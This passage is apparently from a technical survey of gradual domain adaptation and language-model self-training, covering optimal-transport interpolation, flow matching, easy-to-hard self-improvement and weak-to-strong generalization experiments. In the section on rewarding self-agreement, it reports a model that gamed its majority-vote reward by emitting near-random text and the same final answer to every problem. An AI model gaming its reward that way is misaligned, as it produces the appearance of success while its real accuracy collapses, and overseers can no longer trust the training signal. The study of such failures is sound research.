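The multiplicative bound gives a better reason for equal steps, because its factor rises faster and faster as a step approaches the margin. With R = 1, the sharper version of the bound multiplies the source loss by about 1,020 over five steps of 0.5. If one step of 0.9 and four of 0.4 cover the same distance, it multiplies the loss by about 2,470.

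The order of the Wasserstein distance also affects which path is shortest. In the earlier comparison between moving every point and replacing a few at a time, both paths had a length of 10 at order 1, so both are shortest paths by that measure. At order 2, the 20 replacement steps add up to about 45, while the path that moves every point has a length of 10. Minimizing path length at order 1 could therefore produce the kind of path on which gradual self-training failed.

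### When the real change follows a curve

The shortest path from source to target may not be the one the data took. Suppose the two clusters that rotate around a circle of radius 1 have turned by 120 degrees, so each has travelled 2.09 units along the circle. Without labels, the plan that moves the data least sends each source cluster to the nearest target cluster, which is only 1 unit away and belongs to the other class. A chain along this path could have very small steps and keep the clusters well apart, and still get every target label wrong.

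The shortest path can fail even when we know the labels. If the clusters rotate by 180 degrees and we match each class with itself, the straight path is 2 units long, while the path around the circle is 3.14. But on the straight path, the two clusters meet at the centre, where no classifier can tell them apart. The path around the circle keeps them 2 units apart throughout, and gradual self-training can follow it without error.

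Images have a similar problem. The midpoint of a straight line between the pixels of an upright digit and those of the same digit rotated by 45 degrees is a faint double exposure of both, not the digit rotated by 22.5 degrees. He and colleagues show that intermediate images made this way do not resemble a rotation. They get better results by drawing the line between a network's internal features instead.

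Even with features, following the shortest path (the geodesic) from source to target did not help on rotating MNIST. With no real intermediate domains, self-training directly on the target was 50.3 percent accurate, and adding one to four artificial domains along the geodesic lowered accuracy to between 47.2 and 48.5 percent. On colour-shift MNIST, four artificial domains raised accuracy from 40.5 to 79.1 percent. The colour shift adds the same constant to every pixel, so every image moves in a straight line, at least in pixel space. The two datasets differ in other ways, but we would expect this contrast if the geodesic helps only when it is close to the true path.

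A few real intermediate domains can keep the path close to the true one. When a point rotates by 45 degrees, the straight line between its start and end positions passes inside the circle by up to 7.6 percent of the radius. Four real domains in between reduce each gap to 9 degrees and the error to at most 0.3 percent. This may be why artificial domains did help on rotating MNIST once there were four real ones, raising accuracy from 75.5 to as much as 86.4 percent.

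Another option is to follow a known cause of the change. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* concerns models that detect damage in bridges and other structures. It cites an argument by Caseiro and colleagues that following the geodesic may be too restrictive when the data vary in several ways at once. The paper's own method gradually turns one structure into another by changing physical parameters such as shape and material. In one test, the chain runs from a simple model of a bridge to one of an aeroplane. Such a path may not be the shortest, but each domain along it comes from a real structure or a physical simulation of one.

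## Building the intermediate data when none is given

Gradual self-training needs a sequence of intermediate domains, and many people with shifted data do not have one. Some have many unlabelled examples from between the source and the target, but no record of their order. Others have only the source and the target and must create the intermediate data themselves. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) says that requiring real intermediate data is often impractical.

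### Putting mixed data in order

Chen and Chao (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, start from intermediate examples that nobody has sorted into domains. Their intermediate domain labeler (IDOL) first trains a model to score how far along the path from source to target each example seems to be, and sorts the examples by score. It then refines this rough order one domain at a time, starting from the source and grouping the examples closest to the current domain into the next one.

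Choosing candidates by closeness alone could select examples that blur the classes, so the refinement includes a round-trip check. The current classifier labels the candidates, and a new classifier learns from those labels alone. If the new classifier still agrees with the old one on the current domain, the candidates have preserved the distinction between the classes. This check compares pseudo-labels with each other, so it cannot detect mistakes the current classifier already makes.

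The two clusters on a circle show why it helps to search from the most recently chosen domain. Suppose they rotate by 150 degrees, and the intermediate data come from 30, 60, 90 and 120 degrees. After 120 degrees, each cluster is only 60 degrees from the other one's starting point, so without labels, the data from 60 and 120 degrees look equally far from the source, and the data from 90 degrees look furthest away. Sorting by distance from the source therefore gives the wrong order, which can be avoided by always taking the remaining domain nearest to the last one chosen.

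Chen and Chao report accuracy comparable to, and sometimes better than, accuracy with the given order. Other methods choose among whole domains. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes one that selects intermediate domains by how difficult each is and how close each pair is.

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that repeated self-training can work without an explicit order as long as it has the intermediate samples. Kumar and colleagues' experiments with pooled data give this mixed support, because self-training on unordered data worked well on their Gaussian clouds but not on rotating MNIST.

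Huang and colleagues measured the value of the order for their learned flow. Target accuracies in percent were:

| Intermediate domains | Rotating MNIST | Colour-shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.7 | 80.9 | 71.6 |
| In reverse order | 90.7 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 69.2 |
| In random order | 92.8 | 94.7 | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| Only neighbours swapped | 95.6 | 98.0 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
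| In the right order | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

Using intermediate domains in random order works about as well as using none, and using them in reverse order makes results worse. But a roughly correct order preserves over half of the benefit, so a method like IDOL does not have to order the domains perfectly.

### Mixing source and target features

When no intermediate data exist, Abnar and colleagues create virtual examples by mixing a network's internal features. Their method, GIFT, encodes a source example as z and a target example with the same predicted class as z′. The virtual example is

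(1 − λ)z + λz′

The current model labels each intermediate example, and the next model trains on those labels. As the parameter λ rises from 0 to 1, the training data move from source to target.

The pairing is the weak point because it relies on the classifier that needs adapting. In the example of the two moving intervals, the source classifier labels every target point positive. Source negatives then have no target points to pair with, and source positives are paired with target points of both classes.

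He and colleagues pair examples by distance instead, in a method called GOAT (generative gradual domain adaptation with optimal transport). It works as follows:

1. Encode every source and target example with the first layers of a network, and keep those layers fixed.
2. Find the matching γ that minimizes the total cost Σ γᵢⱼ·c(zᵢ, z′ⱼ). Here c is the distance-based cost of moving source features zᵢ to target features z′ⱼ, and γᵢⱼ is the weight of that pair. The weights must use up all the source and target data.
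3. For every matched pair, place a point at ((T − t)/T)·zᵢ + (t/T)·z′ⱼ with weight γᵢⱼ. All the points with the same t form generated domain t.
4. Run gradual self-training on the remaining layers through the generated domains and then the target.

This places the generated domains on the shortest path in feature space, which minimizes the path length in the additive bound. If a few real intermediate domains exist, He and colleagues apply the same steps between each neighbouring pair of domains.

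The matching requires the most computation. For n examples on each side, the exact calculation takes time of order n³ log n. A faster approximation takes about n², but it gives a little weight to nearly every pair, so He and colleagues discard the smallest weights.

GOAT solves the interval example when it matches points by minimizing total squared distance. On a line, this matching keeps the points in order, so it pairs the lower half of the source with the lower half of the target, and each source negative with a target negative 2.5 units to its right. Four generated domains then reproduce the true path exactly, and the error falls from 50 percent to zero.

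This works only because the class proportions stay equal. If 70 percent of the target points were positive, the matching would have to pair some source negatives, 20 percent of the data, with target positives. The points generated for those pairs would cross the gap between the classes that retraining needs.

### When generated domains can replace real ones

The table shows He and colleagues' target accuracies, in percent, with four generated domains and with four real ones, so the number of steps is the same. The last column shows accuracy when generated domains are added to the four real ones, using whichever number of generated domains per gap gave the best result.

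| | No intermediate domains | Four generated | Four real | Four real plus generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating MNIST | 50.3 | 47.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Colour-shift MNIST | 40.5 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 91.8 |
| Portraits | 73.3 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| Cover Type | 63.0 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 69.7 |

Generated domains work as well as real ones on colour-shift MNIST, but on rotating MNIST they do not help at all unless real domains are also available. Portraits, the only one of the four datasets with natural images, behaves more like rotating MNIST: four real domains add nearly 9 points, while four generated ones add less than 1.

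As real domains are added, generated domains help less on colour-shift MNIST but more on rotating MNIST. Their best gain on colour-shift MNIST falls from 38.6 points with no real domains to 14.4 with four, while on rotating MNIST a loss of 1.8 points becomes a gain of 10.9. This is probably because interpolation can follow the straight path of the colour shift without real domains, but can follow a rotation only once real domains have divided it into short pieces.

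The choice of features affects how well a straight line can follow the change. He and colleagues compared encoders on rotating MNIST with two real domains and four generated ones in each gap. Generating the data from pixels gave much lower target accuracy than using the second convolutional layer, which reached 70.3 percent. Accuracy fell again with deeper layers. They do not explain the fall, but deeper layers are closer to the network's predictions, so a misclassified digit may be matched with the wrong class. They compared the layers by target accuracy, which a user without target labels could not do.

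A separate demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The autoencoder was trained only on the source and target digits, but interpolating between its features produced intermediate images that looked properly rotated. A straight line in the right feature space can therefore correspond to a curve in pixel space. The demonstration did not measure classification accuracy.

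He and colleagues also tested whether the matching mattered. With the same number of generated points, random and uniform weights gave no real gain over ordinary gradual self-training, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement. Optimal matching did almost as well as an oracle that paired each digit with its own rotated copy. Those copies exist because this version of the dataset uses the same images at both ends, and real data usually has no such pairs.

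With no real intermediate domains, CoVi, an earlier method that mixes source and target images, reached 40.0 percent accuracy on colour-shift MNIST. This was no better than plain self-training and 39 points below GOAT. With four real intermediate domains, CoVi and GOAT scored almost the same (90.9 and 91.3 percent).

### Learning the path as a continuous flow

GOAT generates a series of intermediate datasets. Other methods learn how points move from the source to the target, often as a velocity field u(z, t), which gives the speed and direction of a point at position z and time t. A source point that follows the field from time 0 to time 1 ends up in the target.

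A normalizing flow is a learned transformation that can run in both directions. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows*, Sagawa and Hino train one to carry target data through the source domain to a mixture of Gaussian clouds, one for each class. Each target example gets the label of the cloud it lands in.

Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use a gradient flow, which *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* describes as carrying samples and their labels together from source to target. Huang and colleagues give the standard formula for one step of such a flow:

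next distribution = the ρ that minimizes W₂²(ρ, current)/(2η) + F(ρ)

The first term penalizes movement, and F is lower the more the data resemble the target. The step size η sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose all the data sit at 0, the target is at 10, F is half the mean squared distance to the target, and η is 0.5. The data then move to 3.3, 5.6 and 7.0, with each step shorter than the last. Each source point keeps its label as it moves, so the label does not have to be predicted again at every step. But if the point drifts into another class, its label becomes wrong.

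Flows that move points differently can match the same source and target distributions. When the two clusters on the circle have swapped places, a flow that leaves every point where it is matches both distributions perfectly but gets every label wrong.

Flow matching, which Huang and colleagues use, makes the velocity field easier to train. It draws a straight line from features z in one domain to features z′ in the next and stops at a random time t:

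zₜ = (1 − t)z + t·z′

The network learns to predict the full displacement, z′ − z, from such points. This is ordinary regression, so training does not have to simulate whole paths. A second flow carries labelled source examples to the current domain, where a fixed source classifier must still classify them correctly. The method therefore uses true labels at every step, unlike gradual self-training.

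Huang and colleagues also give the network the destination z′. The displacement then equals (z′ − zₜ)/(1 − t) for any t < 1, so the network could calculate it without learning how the domains differ. A low flow-matching loss is therefore weak evidence that the network has found the true path.

Huang and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones:

| | Rotating MNIST | Colour-shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
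|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 62.6 | Not reported | 84.6 | Not reported |
| GOAT | 86.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 69.9 |
| Flow matching | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

Flow matching scores best on every dataset, but the rows do not come from one controlled experiment. For instance, GOAT appears to add only 2.6 points to plain gradual self-training on rotating MNIST here, but it added 10.9 in He and colleagues' own experiment.

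Intermediate domains also don't account for most of the lead on rotating MNIST. Flow matching reaches 92.6 percent there without any, already above GOAT's best result with four real ones. The repeated use of source labels and the pairing of examples may each explain part of this. If the second flow carries a source example all the way to its partner in another domain, the encoder learns to give the partner the source example's label. This helps only if the two belong to the same class. Huang and colleagues pair examples by their position in a training batch and do not explain how they fill the batches. If the same digits appeared in the same order in every domain, the pairing would reveal the true labels.

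One experiment rotated the target digits by 60 degrees and varied the angle of a single intermediate domain. Accuracy was highest and most stable when that domain was near 30 degrees, the midpoint. Domains close to either end gave lower accuracy and more variation between runs, but even the worst position was better than no intermediate domain.

The midpoint result agrees with the argument for equal steps. The success of badly placed domains is more surprising, because a domain near the source leaves almost the whole shift to a single step. Longer training may be one reason. The models train for 10 epochs per pair of domains, so adding one intermediate domain doubles the training, wherever it lies.

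Adding more intermediate domains usually improved accuracy, but the gains levelled off. On Portraits, accuracy rose from 80.9 percent with no intermediate domains to 83.2 with one, 86.4 with four and 87.6 with six. On Cover Type, adding one lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 69.2 percent, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all datasets.

They also switched off the flow for part of the chain. On Portraits, accuracy fell to 83.1 percent when the flow was off for the early pairs of domains, but only to 86.1 percent when it was off for the late pairs. Cover Type showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that early mistakes affect everything after them, although the early shifts could also have been harder.

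Flow matching still needs intermediate data. Huang and colleagues say the method requires domains ordered along a meaningful path, and they warn that abrupt changes or missing domains can make the learned path inaccurate.

### From images to networks

*Pave Your Own Path* (Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) extends generated domains to graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, the nodes might be papers and the links citations. The paper's method, GADGET, matches the nodes of two graphs by their features and links, then interpolates both. A link that exists in only one of the graphs has half its strength at the midpoint.

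GADGET can be combined with existing ways of adapting a graph model. Compared with direct adaptation, it raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 percent on airport networks, 3.6 percent on social networks, 3.4 percent on citation networks and 36.5 percent on synthetic graphs. Direct adaptation did better in a few cases, and when there was no shift, the additional self-training only introduced errors.

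Zeng and colleagues also derive an error bound that is meant to explain the best number of steps. With their usual choice of distance, the target loss is at most

source loss + C_f·δ·T + C·d²/T

Here d is the distance between the graphs, δ is the most that a student's output may differ from its teacher's, and C and C_f are constants. More steps increase the second term and reduce the third, so an intermediate T is best. In a test on synthetic graphs, accuracy peaked at three steps.

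However, the third term depends on the overly strong assumption that a model's loss can change by at most a constant times the square of the distance between two graphs. This applies even to a model that is never retrained. If we split the path into more and more pieces, the total change the assumption allows falls towards zero. Taken literally, the assumption implies that the source model already has the same loss on the target and needs no adaptation. The number of steps that worked best in the experiments may still be the right choice, but this bound does not explain why.

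Zeng and colleagues also confirm that their generated graphs lie almost exactly on the shortest path, by finding that the distances between them are nearly proportional to their separation along it. This shows that the interpolation works as designed, but not that a real network would have changed in the same way.

### Where the missing information comes from

Like He and colleagues, Huang and colleagues formally assume that, in some feature space, the same features have the same label probabilities in every domain. The interval example cannot meet this condition, because some inputs change their label and an encoder gives the same input the same features, yet GOAT solves it. In practice, GOAT depends more on whether it matches examples of the same class and whether the line between matched examples avoids other classes.

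The source and target data alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose the two clusters on the circle rotate either 120 degrees forwards or 60 degrees backwards. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, but the target labels are swapped. A method that uses only these data must make the same predictions in both cases, so if it labels a fraction a of the target points correctly in one, it labels 1 − a correctly in the other.

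A method would have to create information about the labels that its inputs do not contain to do well in both cases. Interpolation cannot do this, because it computes every generated point from the source and target examples. It adds an assumption about how the data moved, and the gain on colour-shift MNIST shows how useful a correct assumption can be. In the circle example, one real, unlabelled batch from halfway through the shift would distinguish the two cases. Its clusters would lie at 60 and 240 degrees after the forward rotation, and at 150 and 330 degrees after the backward one.

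Information can also come from outside the two datasets. The method in *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* edits random patches of source images, which preserves each scene's layout more precisely. The editing process must then supply the information about the target's appearance. For bridges and other structures, *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* proposes a distance limit for attempting a transfer. If no known structure is close enough to the target, an engineer can build a computer model that is within the limit of both a known structure and the target. The physics in that model is new information, and the generated domains are only as reliable as the model.

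## Language models that teach themselves harder problems

A language model faces a similar shift when its problems get harder. Suppose it has learned from labelled examples to add numbers of up to 16 digits. It then answers some 17-digit sums, trains on its own answers, moves on to 18 digits, and so on. Each difficulty level is a domain, the labelled levels are the source, and the model's answers are hard pseudo-labels.

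The correct answer to a sum never changes, whereas an input's class could change in the example of the two moving intervals. The model can therefore keep training on its original labelled data in every round. Copying the teacher is also less of a problem here, because a student that reproduces its teacher's 17-digit answers still makes progress if the practice helps it with 18 digits.

### Measuring a step in difficulty

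In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) used steps of one more digit, one more symbol in a string, or one more move through a maze. But counting digits is a poor substitute for the Wasserstein distance. They tested addition in the usual notation (forward) and with every number written backwards, units first (reverse). Each step adds the same number of digits in both notations, but the reverse chain reached 100 digits on its own unfiltered labels, while the forward chain collapsed after a few rounds without a filter.

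Lee and colleagues measured a closer counterpart to the margin. After each round, they counted how many lengths beyond its training data the model could handle with over 99 percent accuracy. A step within this "safe range" produces nearly correct labels, just as a shift smaller than the margin does. Unlike the margin 1/R, which is fixed, the safe range grew from round to round, so later steps could be larger. If a model could always go a quarter further than it had trained, it would get from 16 digits to 61 in six rounds, instead of the 45 needed at one digit per round. Lee and colleagues chose the larger steps for addition and copying by measuring accuracy against true answers, which a real user would not have.

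Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, define the step between neighbouring difficulty levels as the ratio of the model's success rates on them. They study chains in which an outside check removes wrong answers, and in their theory moderate ratios work best. If the levels are almost equally hard, ordering them gains little over mixing them, and if they are far apart in difficulty, the chain needs too many problems per round.

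Their experiments with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, show that training strictly from easy to medium to hard problems isn't always best. On adding and subtracting several numbers, strict ordering beat a fixed mixture by 10.6 percentage points, but drawing only 87 percent of each round's problems from the scheduled level beat the mixture by 17.1. On rounding roots to the nearest integer, strict ordering did 6.6 points worse than the mixture.

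### Longer sums, products and mazes

Lee and colleagues mostly used a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 14 million parameters. For reverse addition, they first trained it on 2 million labelled sums. In each round, the model answered 50,000 new problems one digit longer than before, then trained on a mixture of all its data, with half the weight on the newest answers.

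| Task | Labelled levels | Step per round | Filter | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 1 to 16 digits | 1 digit | None | About 100 digits, near-perfect |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1 to 10 symbols | 1 symbol | None | Over 120 symbols |
| Forward addition | 1 to 10 digits | 1 digit | Length | 70 digits, over 98% accurate |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 by 5 digits | 1 digit in one number | Length and vote | 9 by 9 digits, near-perfect |
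| Shortest path in a maze | 1 to 9 moves | 1 move | Vote | 30 moves |

These results are hard to achieve because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If digit errors are independent, a model that gets 98 percent of 70-digit sums right gets only about one digit in 3,500 wrong.

On problems longer than those in its training data, the model often drops digits or whole steps, so the length filter discards answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the batch. The filter needs no labels, but it relies on a person knowing that harder problems of this kind have longer answers.

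For the vote on multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five networks separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, the networks were right 31 percent of the time on average, but 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were right. The vote helps because correct answers always match, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. It also depends on the networks staying different from one another. When all five trained on the same self-generated labels, the vote worked less well on longer problems. Training a single network on five times as many unfiltered labels made it worse.

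Small increases in difficulty and filtering both mattered for multiplication. Adding a digit to both numbers at once gave poor results. With smaller increases but no filter, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit products was only 13.7 percent after seven rounds, while the combined filters made it nearly perfect. When the model had to give the product without writing out intermediate steps, it barely generalized to longer numbers, so self-training could not start.

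### When wrong labels pass a threshold

Lee and colleagues call the typical failure an error avalanche. For reverse addition, they compared the accuracy of the labels at one length with the next model's accuracy at the following length, which was lower in most cases. This comes close to measuring the error recursion directly, although it doesn't separate inherited mistakes from the extra difficulty of a longer sum.

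They then added artificial mistakes to the labels at round 5 or round 20 and ran the chain for five more rounds. The model tolerated these mistakes up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy crashed. The threshold was higher at round 20, when the model had practised on many more lengths.

Dropping digits or changing them by one near the end of the answer, as the model tends to do, did more harm than replacing the whole answer with a random number. In a separate test, the model still performed well when up to 80 percent of its newest labels were random numbers. Its own labels did more harm than labels with random errors and similar accuracy. This matches the earlier finding that scattered errors are easier to correct than errors that similar examples share.

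The chain can also keep improving without correcting its old mistakes. With further rounds, the model became less accurate on the problems it had originally mislabelled, because it memorized the wrong answers. But it often treated these errors as exceptions and still learned to solve longer problems.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The vote can also serve as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to a problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B sample 32 answers to each maths problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they did not raise the difficulty as training went on.

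At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with true answers, and on two of the three training sets it matched that model's best accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The agreement reward jumped just as accuracy on other problems fell. By then the model was producing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

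That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because the labels come from the model's current answers. If all 32 answers are 7, the majority answer is 7 and every sample gets the full reward, even if 7 is wrong. Like the unlabelled loss U, the reward measures only how consistent the model's answers are.

Shafayat and colleagues therefore stored the original model's majority answers and trained against those. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy. A model that answers 7 to everything is then rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 7. Plain gradual self-training has similar protection within each step, because the teacher labels the whole domain before the student starts training. But fixed labels reduce the chain to a single step, and their mistakes stay in the training data.

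Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the original model's answers agreed most often, which can be selected without true answers. The model kept improving over three passes through the data and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on the full set with true answers. They did not then move on to the harder problems, so the result supports starting with easy ones but does not test a full chain.

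He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, and found the same rise and fall with every one. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy, and much less on the details of the training method.

### Why many wrong labels can do little harm

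A majority vote works even though it reinforces a wrong answer whenever that answer is the most common. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines a batch of many problems, and each problem contributes less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that same problem. Wrong labels therefore do lasting harm only if they push the model in the same direction.

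Suppose each reward is flipped at random with probability ε. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε, a difference of 1 − 2ε. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its problem, so only this difference matters. At ε = 0.3, the average update is 40 percent of its normal size but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. In one model, flipping 20 percent of the rewards at random left the estimated cosine with the correct update at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that favoured short answers lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31 percent by that rule lowered it to −0.13. Majority-vote errors had a similar effect to random ones.

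Over a whole run, the majority vote is still a worse source of labels than the true answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 20 updates with majority labels raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while true labels raised it to 84.5 percent. Over nine updates examined closely, the errors also added up slightly faster than random ones would.

Wilson and colleagues prefer labels from the current model because labels from the frozen original were nearly as accurate but gave much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues' results favour frozen labels. The findings may be compatible, since Wilson and colleagues measured individual updates early in training, while Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over much longer runs.

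### Models that write their own problems

Lee and colleagues supplied the harder problems, but a model can also write them. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them, and the solver's majority answers serve as labels. According to He, Zuo and colleagues, the problem-setter's reward is highest when the solver's confidence is near 50 percent. The solver can learn the most from such problems, but their majority labels are less reliable than those of easy problems. The same tradeoff arises when confidence filters discard the points that would move the boundary.

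DiagEvo, the system in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), keeps questions whose majority answer has a moderate share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. A question can still pass this filter when most of the sampled answers share the same mistake. The average maths score peaked in the fifth of seven rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study that treats collapse as the default outcome of such self-play unless the system controls what enters the training set and ties its reward to something real.

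*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a loop generating both questions and answers cannot add information on its own. The long addition chains are consistent with this, because people supplied the initial labels, put the problems in order and chose the filters. The short sums also already contain the rule for longer ones, so training only had to make the model better at applying it.

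A rule for combining easy answers can also add information. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a long sum into blocks, let the model add each block, and joined the results. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give the label 3377 for 1133 + 2244. Training on labels built this way helped the model solve harder problems in addition and in finding routes through connected rooms, while training on its direct answers to the full problems gave little or no improvement. Direct answers worked far better for Lee and colleagues, who lengthened the problems by one digit per round instead of two and discarded short answers. These choices may explain part of the difference.

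Final accuracy also depended heavily on the starting model. A model that solved 99.4 percent of single rooms ended with 80.9 percent accuracy on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9 percent ended at 19.4 percent. If each 13-room route were built from 13 independent single-room predictions, the stronger model would label 92 percent of these routes correctly and the weaker one 5 percent.

The rule for joining answers can fail even when every part is correct. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 33105 for 1160 + 2245, when the answer is 3405. Shin and colleagues filtered out such cases, and the model still learned to solve them. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining two strings can create a run longer than any in either part, but the combined labels never include these longer runs. When the new run was three symbols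 longer than any run in the parts, accuracy was close to zero, with or without a filter.

### When an outside check replaces the model's judgement

A chain stops being self-training when a teacher's wrong answer can no longer become a label. A proof checker prevents this for formal proofs by rejecting any invalid step, although someone still has to ensure that the formal statement is the intended one. Unit tests give less protection because they run a program on a limited set of inputs, and a wrong program may pass them all.

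Small gaps in a check matter more as the problems get harder. The table shows how many of the accepted labels would be wrong if a check accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones.

| Share of problems the model solves | 1% of wrong answers pass | 10% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 3% | 24% | 76% |

The check is equally strict in every row, but at the bottom few answers are correct, so the mistakes that pass the check make up a larger share of the accepted answers. If those mistakes have something in common, the model learns them from its own output, as it would in self-training without a check.

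In the mazes, Lee and colleagues tried two checks, one that every move was legal and one that the path ended in the right place. Checking the moves helped much more than checking only the end. But the vote, which uses no outside information, did about as well as the checks, so an outside check does not always add much when the model's errors are scattered.

Even a perfect check cannot guarantee progress. In Liu and colleagues' chain, the model trains only on its correct answers, so a weak model has few examples to learn from. If V is the share of problems it solves, and we leave out two small correction terms, their lower bound for the next round is

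next V ≥ 1 − k/√V

where k shrinks as the number of problems per round grows. With k = 0.2, a model that starts at 10 percent has guarantees of 37, 67, 76 and 77 percent over the next four rounds. A model that starts at 4 percent has no guarantee at all.

Near the dividing line of 4.4 percent, the factor a in the error recursion is about 11, so small differences grow quickly. Near 77 percent, where the guarantee levels off, a is only 0.15. The outside check removes wrong labels, but a weak teacher still weakens the student by supplying too few correct ones.

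Liu and colleagues saw the effect of such a shortage on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 600 problems per round, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 27.5 to 23.5 percent over three rounds, but with 2,400 it rose to 30.7 percent. Longer training can also make a model worse even when an outside grader supplies the rewards. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model trained this way on code problems that improved at first and then declined at the same task.

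A check that supplies the correct answer avoids the shortage, because the model can also learn from problems it failed to solve. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. If at least one of four predictions was wrong, the program joined the training set with the interpreter's output as its label. This is the opposite of a confidence filter, which discards doubtful cases.

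Over three rounds, the training set grew to 300, 900 and then 2,100 programs, and Schröder retrained the original model on the full set each time. Average accuracy on 2,340 new test programs rose from 8.3 percent to 8.7, 13.8 and then 16.7 percent. To test whether repeating the process helped, Schröder also trained the original model once on 2,100 programs that the original model had proposed. This version reached 14.6 percent, 2.1 points below the result after three rounds, but the difference was too uncertain to show that repetition helped. The same process brought no gain on tasks in code repositories or for an agent with 27 billion parameters.

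## Chains of ever stronger students

In the chains described so far, each student had the same capacity as its teacher. Researchers have also tested chains in which each student is a larger language model than the one that labels its training data. These chains test, on a small scale, the plan to use a series of ever stronger models to supervise AI systems that surpass people.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment with pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. One step works like this:

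1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Let it label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling for the student.

The usual measure of weak-to-strong generalization, in which the student outperforms its teacher, is the performance gap recovered:

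recovery = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered 50 percent of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copies its teacher exactly also scores 60 percent and recovers none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10 percent.

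### What replaces the shift

Gradual self-training uses the same family of models throughout while the data shift, whereas in a chain of ever stronger students the model grows and the data distribution can stay fixed. In the chess chain that Burns and colleagues built, each student trained on 50,000 new puzzles from the same collection, so the shift Δ was zero at every step. Without a shift, a teacher's answers don't go out of date. A student that copies its teacher therefore only wastes its extra ability, while in gradual self-training copying fails because the decision boundary has to follow the data.

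| Gradual self-training | Chain of growing models |
|---|---|
| Shift per step, Δ | The difference in capability between teacher and student, which is not a distance between datasets |
| Margin, 1/R | No counterpart; only a test with true labels shows how large a gap the student can bridge |
| Limit on the student's slope | Brief fine-tuning; explicit regularization did not help |
| Hard labels | Hard labels for chess, soft ones for the other two tasks |
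| No counterpart | What the student learned in pretraining |

The third row is surprising, given how much the gradual chain depended on regularization. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight penalties, dropout, and a method that restricts fine-tuning to small, simple changes, but none gave a significant improvement. Their students already imitated the teacher poorly, and larger students repeated the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although all of them were trained to reproduce its labels.

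Training length did act as a constraint. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that peak requires true labels.

Soft labels can stall a gradual chain, but they could work here because a pretrained student does not start from the teacher's answer, and brief training does not move it all the way to that answer (see the last row of the table).

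### Two models in between

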